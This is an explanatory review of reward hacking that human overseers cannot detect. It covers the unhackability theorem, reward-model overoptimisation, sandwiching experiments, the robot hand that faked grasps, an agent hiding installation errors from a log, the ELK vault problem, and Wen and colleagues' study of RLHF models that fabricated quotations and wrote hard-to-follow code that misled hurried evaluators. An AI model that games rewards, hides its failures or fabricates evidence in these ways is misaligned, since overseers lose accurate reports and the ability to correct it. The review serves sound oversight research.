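# Can People Still Detect Reward Hacking When They Cannot See the Flaw Being Exploited?

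## What it means for an exploit to be undetectable

Reward hacking happens when a machine learning system raises the score it is trained to optimise without a matching rise in what its designers wanted. In a well-known early case, a boat in a racing game learned from points to go round in circles collecting power-ups and ignore the course. Anyone who watched the boat could see the fault. Many language models learn from human approval instead, so their score depends on the judgement of the people who rate them. If those people miss a certain kind of error, training rewards that error along with the good work, and the same people will struggle to notice that anything has gone wrong.

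In this report, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. The overseer is the person or model whose judgement supplies or checks the reward. An exploit is a behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the score.

### How judgements become a reward

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. First, people rate outputs, often by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. Engineers then use these ratings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for the kinds of answers people preferred. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher with the reward model, usually within some limit on how far the policy may drift from its starting point. The reward model replaces human raters in this last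 step because paying people to judge every answer the algorithm tries would cost too much. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps but uses a language model as the rater.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards in this process. The true reward measures what the designers want, such as whether an answer is correct. Determining it typically takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. The human reward is the score people give with the time, skill and information they have. The training reward is the score the algorithm optimises. It is normally the output of a reward model trained to imitate the human reward, so it has the raters' weaknesses as well as some of its own.

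An exploit can therefore sit in either of two gaps. Some exploits raise only an automatic score, such as the reward model's. One summarisation model, for example, learned to do well on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, by writing barely readable text. A person who looks at such a summary will notice the problem and reject it, so Wen and colleagues consider this kind of exploit less harmful, though this depends on somebody looking. It is also easier for a policy to learn, since the policy trains directly on the automatic score and never on the human one.

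Other exploits also fool the person, even without any intention to deceive. Suppose raters are swayed by confident rhetoric. A reward model trained on their ratings will probably score such rhetoric highly, and a policy optimised against that model will produce more of it. The raters will then like the output because of the same rhetoric that earned it a high score.

### Why a rising approval rate settles nothing

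Suppose a policy is right 50% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The 30% is the judge's false positive rate. The judge then approves 60% of all answers (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). After some training, it approves 75%. At least three explanations could account for that increase.

| | Correct answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval |
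|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| After: the policy is right more often | 75% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| After: its wrong answers convince more often | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| After: it is wrong more often and more convincing | 40% | 90% | 65% | 75% |

Nobody can distinguish these using approval alone, because approval is a single number affected by at least two unknown quantities. A larger sample of ratings would make the 75% figure more precise but would not resolve the ambiguity.

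*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard correction for cases where a language model does the judging. If the judge's error rates are known, one can calculate the share of correct answers by subtracting the false positive rate from the approval rate, then dividing by the acceptance rate for right answers minus the false positive rate. With the rates from before training, this gives (0.75 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 75%, which is right for the second row of the table but far too high for the third. With fresh rates for the third row, the formula gives (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60), or 50%, which is correct. So the correction works only if someone remeasures the judge's errors on the new policy's outputs, and that requires a set of outputs whose correctness is known without relying on the judge.

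Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. Youden's J summarises how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On biology questions, one language-model judge had a J of about 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Reusing the rates could even produce a confident verdict in favour of the worse model. Neither model had been trained against the judge. Training against a judge favours the answers on which it errs, so it should make the error rates less stable.

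In the table, J falls from 0.6 before training to 0.3 in the third row. If J reached zero, the judge would accept wrong answers as often as right ones, so its verdicts would contain no information about correctness, and the correction would fail because it would divide by zero. By this standard, an exploit is undetectable to a given overseer when that overseer, with the time, skill and view available, accepts outputs containing it as readily as correct ones. This depends on the overseer as well as the exploit, since someone with ten minutes may miss a programming error that is obvious to someone with an afternoon. In most real cases, detection becomes less reliable but is still possible.

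### The theorem on unhackable rewards

An imperfect training reward is safe from this problem if raising it never lowers the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proved that this is a very demanding requirement.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It has finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions (at least two). A stationary policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and its value J(π) is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards usually discounted. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

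J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if they rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable. A reward function is trivial on the set if every policy there has the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order.

The theorem is that, in any such environment, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it. "Contains an open set" means, roughly, that the set includes some policy and every policy reachable from it by small changes in the action probabilities. The set of all stationary policies meets this condition. So does the set of policies within any fixed positive distance of the best achievable value, so considering only good policies does not avoid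 the result. A reward is therefore unhackable on such a set only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it is constant and so teaches nothing.

This is because a policy's value is a linear function of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Within an open set of policies, we can shift these frequencies slightly in any feasible direction. Unless the two rewards point in the same direction, some shift will raise the policy's value under one reward and lower it under the other.

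In an example adapted from the paper, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean or not clean each room, its reward and the owner's never strictly disagree. They can disagree if the robot is allowed to randomise. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else earns 0.5 on both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the robot's reward and 1 on the owner's. The first policy therefore scores higher on the robot's reward but lower on the owner's.

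Safe partners are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues showed that every reward then has a safe, non-trivial, non-equivalent partner, provided that the policies do not all have the same visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, two non-constant linear scores can only rank the policies in the same order or in exactly the reverse order.

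The theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists. It does not show that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, and the paper states explicitly that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition of hackability is also symmetric, so it counts harmless disagreements between rewards. For example, a pair of rewards is hackable if a dishwashing robot could score badly at dishes while solving climate change, but nobody needs to worry about training stumbling on that policy. The theorem also may not cover a given language model, because a network with far fewer weights than there are possible prompts may reach only a thin slice of the space of policies, with no open set inside. For infinite sets of that kind, the paper gives one example where a safe partner reward exists and one where none does.

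The definitions don't involve an overseer, so they also cover flaws that people can see. The robot that leaves the kitchen dirty, for example, is exploiting a flaw that its owner will soon discover. The theorem gives a reason to expect flaws in almost any training reward, but it doesn't address whether people can see them. The definitions are narrower in one respect than the definition of reward hacking above, because they require the true reward to fall. Under them, the fourth row of the table would count as a disagreement between approval and correctness, but the third row, where approval rises and correctness doesn't change, would not.

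### Over-optimisation against a stand-in for people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first careful measurements of what happens as optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's score for the policies' answers first rose and then fell. When the policy wrote many answers and the small model picked one, the score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's ordinary output and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation lowers it.

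*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later repeated the design with newer models and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, if the policy is allowed to move far enough. This growth is very slow, since doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power.

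Both studies examine the gap between the training reward and the labels. They define the labels as correct, so they cannot reveal errors in the labels. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work, and mentioned labellers who choose options that only appear to match what they want. More ratings make the reward model match its raters more closely, including any blind spot they share.

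### How an experimenter can see what the subjects miss

To study an exploit that people miss, experimenters need another way to detect it. The simplest is a gold label, a trusted answer that they hide from both the policy and the judge and use to measure the true reward. QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on long passages, is a convenient source of gold labels because several readers with no time limit settled the correct answers. Experimenters can give other people a few minutes with the same questions and count how often they accept a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues studied hurried human judges this way, comparing the counts before and after training to distinguish the second row of the table from the third.

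*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed a broader design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries, without help from the more capable group, to get the model to perform as well as that group would have judged possible. The design is practice for scalable oversight, the search for methods that let weaker overseers reliably supervise stronger systems.

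*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which experts appear only at the end of each cycle, to check whether the non-experts succeeded. Its experiment simplified this design by using existing answer keys in place of experts and letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it. On specialist exam questions, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model's best result was 66%. On QuALITY with a five-minute limit, participants averaged 49% alone and 77% with help, and the model's best result was 67%.

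The paper treats this result as encouraging, and it is evidence that an unreliable assistant can still be useful. But the error rates at high confidence matter more for the question here. When the participants' combined answer carried the maximum possible confidence, it was still wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% of the time on QuALITY. The participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they lacked the knowledge to check them, so those answers looked to them like the others.

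The results cover only four participants per task and exclude one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers of a stronger system would not. Nobody optimised the model against these participants during the experiment, so the errors show what they could miss but not what training would have taught the model to exploit.

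Researchers still use this design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, non-experts direct a model that drafts software requirements, and success is measured by how close they come to expert supervision. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory applying scalable oversight protocols in production.

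Every sandwiching experiment needs experts who are better than the model at the task. Once a model is better than all people, there may be no expert to consult and no answer key to hide. In an appendix on this problem, Cotra started from the assumption that techniques that work in many sandwiching experiments have a good chance of still working at that stage, though she was very unsure what it would look like. The assumption may well be right, but sandwiching experiments cannot test it directly because they depend on those experts.

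### What to ask of each case

The same three questions apply to all the cases that follow, from a simulated robot to language models that argue before a judge.

Whether an exploit is undetectable depends partly on what the overseer can observe. A person who sees one camera angle is a different detector from one who sees a finished answer or a full record of a model's actions, and each has a different false positive rate.

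The discovery of an exploit is evidence that oversight worked if the ordinary judges noticed it while judging. If an engineer with wider access or an experimenter with hidden gold labels found it instead, the ordinary judges may still have been unable to detect it. The known cases are also unavoidably a selected sample, because they leave out exploits that nobody has found.

A method that detects an exploit today may fail against a more capable policy, because it depends on conditions that may no longer hold. Gold labels require someone who knows the answer, and reading a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning reveals the exploit.

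## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object

An early system trained on human preferences learned an exploit that depended on the camera's position. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the reward function. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal. In this early form of RLHF, the algorithm selected new comparisons throughout training, favoring those where its predictions of the person's choice were least certain.

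The method needed little human effort. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A person made these in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

Another robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. A flat image from one angle gives few clues to depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. The evaluators rewarded these apparent grasps, and training reinforced the behavior.

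OpenAI did not report who noticed the trick or how. The trick would have been easy to confirm, since a simulator stores the positions of the hand and the object as numbers, and a second camera angle would have shown the gap between them. Because the flaw was in the evaluators' view, the researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

This remedy worked because somebody already knew that the evaluators were missing depth information. More time with the original clips might not have helped them. If a real grasp and a fake one produce the same picture, a person who sees only that picture must accept both equally often, however long they look.

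### Rewards inferred from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in general when the evaluator sees only part of what happens. In their model, a run of the agent is a sequence of states *s* with a true return G(*s*), the sum of its rewards. The evaluator sees only the observations O(*s*), such as camera images or a log file. Several different runs may produce the same observations *o*, so the evaluator has a belief B(*s′* | *o*), which assigns a probability to each run that might lie behind them. The evaluator then judges a run by its expected return under this belief:

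G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s′* | O(*s*)) G(*s′*), summed over all runs *s′*.

In the model, the evaluator usually prefers the run with the higher expected return, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything, so given unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs instead of G, up to a constant. The designers want a policy π with a high average true return, J(π), but the algorithm searches for one with a high average apparent return, J_obs(π).

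The evaluator can be wrong about a run in either direction. The overestimation error E⁺ and the underestimation error E⁻ are

E⁺(*s*) = max(0, G_obs(*s*) − G(*s*)) and E⁻(*s*) = max(0, G(*s*) − G_obs(*s*)).

Writing Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for the averages of these errors over a policy's runs, Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy π_ref:

- Deceptive inflation: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The policy looks better than the reference, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
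- Overjustification: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but the policy achieves less.

The robot hand fits the first definition if the reference is a robot that actually grasps the object. The word "deceptive" does not imply intent, because the definition refers only to the evaluator's errors and the policy's score. Overjustification is less obviously a fault, because it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

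### An example in which hiding a failure pays

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads the log. Installing the graphics drivers adds 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards, which adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also discard error messages, so that a failed installation does not appear in the log. People dislike hidden failures, so we assume a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than an open one.

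A log that mentions only the drivers now has two explanations. Either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who considers these equally likely will value this log at −2.

Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. An agent that logs its errors gets 11 or −4, an average of 3.5, and the evaluator sees those same values. An agent that hides its errors gets 11 or −5, an average of 3.0, but the evaluator sees 11 or −2, an average of 4.5. RLHF therefore favours hiding errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, so the average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero when the agent logs its errors.

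The result is worse when the installation rarely works. The table applies the same formulas to a success rate of 10%.

| Policy | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% success) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (10% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −0.7 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

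When the installation has a 10% chance of working, the best policy is to stop and avoid the likely failure, but hiding failures looks better to the evaluator. An agent that stops always leaves a silent log, which the evaluator distrusts. An agent that hides its errors leaves the same log when it fails, but it occasionally produces a visible success. Hiding therefore looks better than stopping whenever the installation has any chance of working, however suspicious the evaluator is.

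More suspicion can make open logging look better than hiding. With these numbers, that happens once the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a 5/6 chance of concealing a failure. But this doesn't make RLHF select the policy of stopping. If the evaluator puts that chance at 90% and the success rate is 10%, RLHF selects the agent that tries CUDA and logs its errors. The installation will probably fail, and attempting it has a true value of −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping. This is overjustification, because the agent's only advantage is that the evaluator can see it has hidden nothing.

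Lang and colleagues also ran this example with a simulated evaluator, and the learned policy switched from hiding to open logging at the predicted threshold. This confirms the calculation but provides little evidence about how real people interpret logs.

### What the theorem assumes about the evaluator

A key theorem in the paper compares a truly optimal policy π\* with a policy π_obs that is optimal according to RLHF. If π\* does not maximise the apparent return and π_obs does not maximise the true return, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π\*.

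The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

Moving from π\* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side increases. The right side must increase too, meaning overestimation rises or underestimation falls. If overestimation rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen. If underestimation falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, because J has fallen.

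The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The evaluator's belief can be any probability distribution over runs, sensible or not, but it must depend only on the observations, so the evaluator cannot know which policy produced them. An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment would be right on average, and J_obs would equal J. In the example, someone who knew that the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors would correctly value a silent log at −5. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, and such an evaluator could give correct feedback without watching at all.

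Like the theorem on unhackable rewards, this result concerns which policies score best and doesn't show that training will find them. It also assumes that evaluators calculate expected returns, which real people don't. Lang and colleagues regard this assumption as optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

### Recovering the true reward from a known blind spot

If the designers knew what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, they could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues proved exactly when this is possible. Even with unlimited comparisons, the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value assigned to each set of observations. Suppose we add some function G′ to the true return. If G′ averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation, the choices stay the same, so no algorithm can use them to distinguish the two returns.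 The true return can be recovered, up to a constant, only if no such G′ exists apart from zero. G′ must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, and sometimes no nonzero function meets both conditions.

In the CUDA example, the algorithm can't recover the evaluator's values from their choices. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Suppose the evaluator considers both cases equally likely and values each at 11. They would make the same choices if they valued the installation at 111 with error messages off and −89 with them on, since the average is still 11. An algorithm with a perfect model of the evaluator could infer the second pair of values and train the agent to hide its errors.

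Recovery works in a similar example where the agent installs Python and then, optionally, a library called NumPy. If NumPy installs successfully but the log doesn't record it, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. Other runs have unambiguous logs, which provide enough information about the individual states to determine the value of stopping. The value of the unrecorded success can then be calculated from that value and the average value of the ambiguous log.

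In four small experiments where ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy, modelling the evaluator's belief led to the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also proved that, when the return is recoverable, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the result. Finding out what the evaluator believes is a larger problem, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody has beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment. As an alternative, they mention letting the evaluator ask the AI system about whatever the view leaves out, but this helps only if the answers are honest.

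### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how to train a system to give such answers. Its example is a vault that protects a diamond, with many sensors and with machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it for them. A predictor takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would then record. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks actions whose predicted videos score well.

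Some of those actions may replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The owners could install more cameras, including cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough system might find a way to defeat all the sensors at once. Sending a person to inspect the vault adds another sensor, but in the worst case the system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself. The white lines that fixed the problem with the robot hand were a similar improvement, and they worked against a policy that didn't interfere with the new view.

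But the predictor seems to contain the missing information. To predict correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond, it must somehow represent the tampering. The paper uses "latent knowledge" to mean facts that the model uses to make its predictions but that the predicted video doesn't show. The proposal is to add a reporter, another part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train the reporter on simple situations where they are confident of the answers, and hope that it would still answer truthfully in harder ones.

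Two very different reporters could result:

- A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond's location and converts it into an answer.
- A human simulator takes the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple situations, the person's conclusion is correct, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. More examples of this kind wouldn't separate them. They disagree only when people would be fooled, and people can't label those cases correctly. If the evaluators mislabel some training examples, the human simulator does better because it reproduces their mistakes. Training the vault system on the human simulator's answers would again reward any tampering that fools people.

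### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues tested solutions with a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a plausible case where it fails. One such case is enough to reject the method, because they want a guarantee that holds however the model works internally.

The builder might first have a person operate the vault and try to fool human observers. The operator knows what happened and can label the result correctly, so a reporter that imitates the observers will get some answers wrong. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws that a person could exploit, and the operator uses one that the observers overlook. The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks for all hundred. That reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

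AI assistants could extend what people understand, perhaps with methods such as debate to keep the assistants honest. Even if those methods work perfectly, the breaker can object that training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training one that can also explain it. For example, a future model might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the compute needed for a model that could explain why. An assistant trained with a practical amount of compute might then leave people unaware of something the predictor uses.

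A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and have them adopt it. But the most accurate picture may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. It might describe only atoms, or use concepts that people do not have. Someone could use it to predict the video and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there.

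### Penalties on the wrong kind of reporter

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, the builder could penalise complexity, which might lead training to favour the direct translator. The translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the mapping may grow as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, and the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so with a big enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator.

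Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on computing time more promising, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator has to work out the human's view of the situation from scratch. The breaker answers that the training questions may not require much human reasoning, so the simulator could still be faster. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether cleverly designed questions would make the direct translator the faster of the two.

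In another idea, the builder penalises reporters that depend on the predictor's late calculations, because a translator can stop once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, while a simulator seems to need the final video. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera perfectly and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. The penalty would therefore favour a reporter that answers as soon as it can predict what people will believe.

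The builder could also penalise reporters that work with many predictors. This should count against the simulator, which works with any predictor that produces a video, while a translator is tied to one. But a simulator could check which predictor it was attached to and give nonsense answers with any except the original. This check would be easy if the original predictor had a short description.

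Finally, people could compare answers across situations. If a reporter admits tampering when it is obvious but denies it in an almost identical case where it is hidden, the inconsistency would expose its dishonesty. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to give consistent false answers. Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check may make honest answers much easier to compute than consistent false ones.

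These counterexamples show that the methods can fail, but not how often they would. The paper accepts that ordinary training on easy questions might produce honest reporters in practice. Christiano put the chance of a solution that works in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

Since then, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have turned part of the argument into a theorem. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback during training is correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers that its evaluators would judge true. In their simplest example, a system answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have the same readings but no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback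 cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone.

Their drone example shows that access to every sensor may not be enough either. The drone sends its operator all the readings from its camera and laser scanner, but the operator cannot interpret the raw laser data. The drone may therefore estimate the shapes around it much better than the operator can, even though both have the same information. The theorem shows that behavioural training cannot guarantee an honest system, but such training could still produce one often. The theorem also does not cover methods that use a model's internal state as well as its answers.

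## Question answering and code judged by people with little time

The evaluators of the robot hand lacked information about depth. Wen and colleagues studied evaluators who had the information they needed to find errors but little time. These evaluators accepted far more wrong answers from language models trained with RLHF than from the same models before that training. Critics have since found serious faults in the training setup, so the experiment is better evidence about the evaluators than about RLHF.

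### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). QuALITY normally offers four answers to each question, but the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to pick one and write an argument for it.

The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on a given input and check its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

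Both policies started from small open models with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 learned the reading task by imitating existing answers and arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder learned the programming task by imitating reference solutions. The researchers then optimised these models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, against one of three training rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for reading, which imitated about 8,500 human verdicts on answers and arguments. The verdicts came from an earlier study of debate, whose judges had no time limit.
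- A general reward model for reading, trained on about 38,700 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and choose the better one.
- A fixed rule for programming, which gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the starting model passed most often.

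The researchers used the programming rule in place of human raters because they had no large set of human verdicts on programs. In a pilot study, their evaluators mostly tried programs on simple inputs, writing an average of 2.4 tests each time. The rule's verdicts matched the evaluators' almost as well as the evaluators' matched each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. The true reward had a lower correlation with the evaluators' verdicts, 0.49.

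The researchers built a known human weakness into the programming reward, so the result shows what can happen when a reward closely matches how hurried people test code. A reward model trained on ratings might match their testing less closely, or have other flaws that people would notice.

### The evaluators and their verdicts

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and kept 35 after a trial round. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, and kept 10. In the trial round, they removed people who simply agreed with the model, wrote careless tests or seemed to submit text from ChatGPT. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than many paid raters.

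Readers had three minutes to judge an answer and its argument, with the full passage on screen. Programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own inputs. Everyone reported their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew whether the model produced an output before or after training.

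The study used 250 questions from each dataset. On 200 of them, the two versions of the policy were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. They differed on the other 50, and the researchers reweighted the results to represent the whole dataset. The false positive rates use only the questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each setting, so the trained policy can't have looked more misleading just because it failed on different questions.

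| Training reward | Change in approval | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Rise in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

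The error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, counting both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so approval rose mainly for other reasons. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

These increases are in percentage points, which are easy to misread. Gizmodo, for example, reported that people became "24 percent more likely" to approve a wrong answer, but relative to the starting rate of 41.0%, the increase was nearly 60%.

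The approval and error rates together also indicate what kind of new mistakes people made. Both rates include the wrong answers people accepted, so subtracting the error rate from the approval rate leaves the right answers they accepted minus the right answers they rejected. This difference hardly changed with the general reward model (+2.0 points) or in programming (−0.1). If correctness stayed about the same, people judged right answers as well as before in those settings, and the new mistakes were wrong answers they accepted. With the task-specific reward model, the difference fell by 9.6 points, so people probably rejected more right answers too.

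After training, readers also gave full confidence to more wrong answers, while programmers more often chose 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. The pay scheme makes these figures hard to interpret. A programmer earned $2 for either answering "unsure" or giving a wrong verdict at 75% confidence, so a guess cost nothing. Wen and colleagues designed the scheme this way to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities. The scheme was the same before and after training, so it doesn't explain the rise in errors.

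### Checks on effort and on the reward

The evaluators seem to have tried at least as hard with the trained policy's outputs as with the others. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

The error rate rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward model, 76% of readers with the general one and 90% of programmers, so a few gullible people don't account for the result either. Paired tests of these changes gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result only just meets the usual 0.05 threshold, which is unsurprising with ten programmers.

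Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards, so reinforcement learning does not always make wrong outputs as convincing as it did with those rewards.

For the reading task, however, the control changed two things at once. The true reward depended only on which answer the policy chose, so it gave the policy no incentive to argue well. Readers often found the resulting arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". A fairer comparison would have rewarded both a correct answer and a good argument for it, since a policy trained that way might also have become more persuasive when wrong.

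### How the outputs changed

The reading policy invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the chosen answer, and people noticed. After training, it looked more like real evidence. On one question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, both versions chose the wrong answer. The trained policy supported it with long quotations about economic returns, full of figures in the millions and billions, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

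A reader can catch an invented quotation by searching the passage for it, but a search won't show that a real quotation fails to support the claim. In one story, beings called Belphins are robots. The earlier policy and the trained policy both argued that the Belphins were an alien race and quoted the text as support. An evaluator saw that the earlier policy's quotation was no evidence against their being robots, but the trained policy's quotation won approval.

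The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent. Before training, an argument might support answer A for several sentences and then conclude in favour of B, and evaluators used such contradictions to reject arguments. Training removed many of these contradictions and replaced obvious errors about cause and effect with subtler ones.

In programming, wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though those tests were not used in training. In one case, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the starting policy's program passed 58.3%. The evaluators noticed that the starting policy's program was wrong because it was divided into clear parts, which made the mistake easy to find. The trained policy's program had nested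 loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so the evaluators relied on their tests, all of which it passed.

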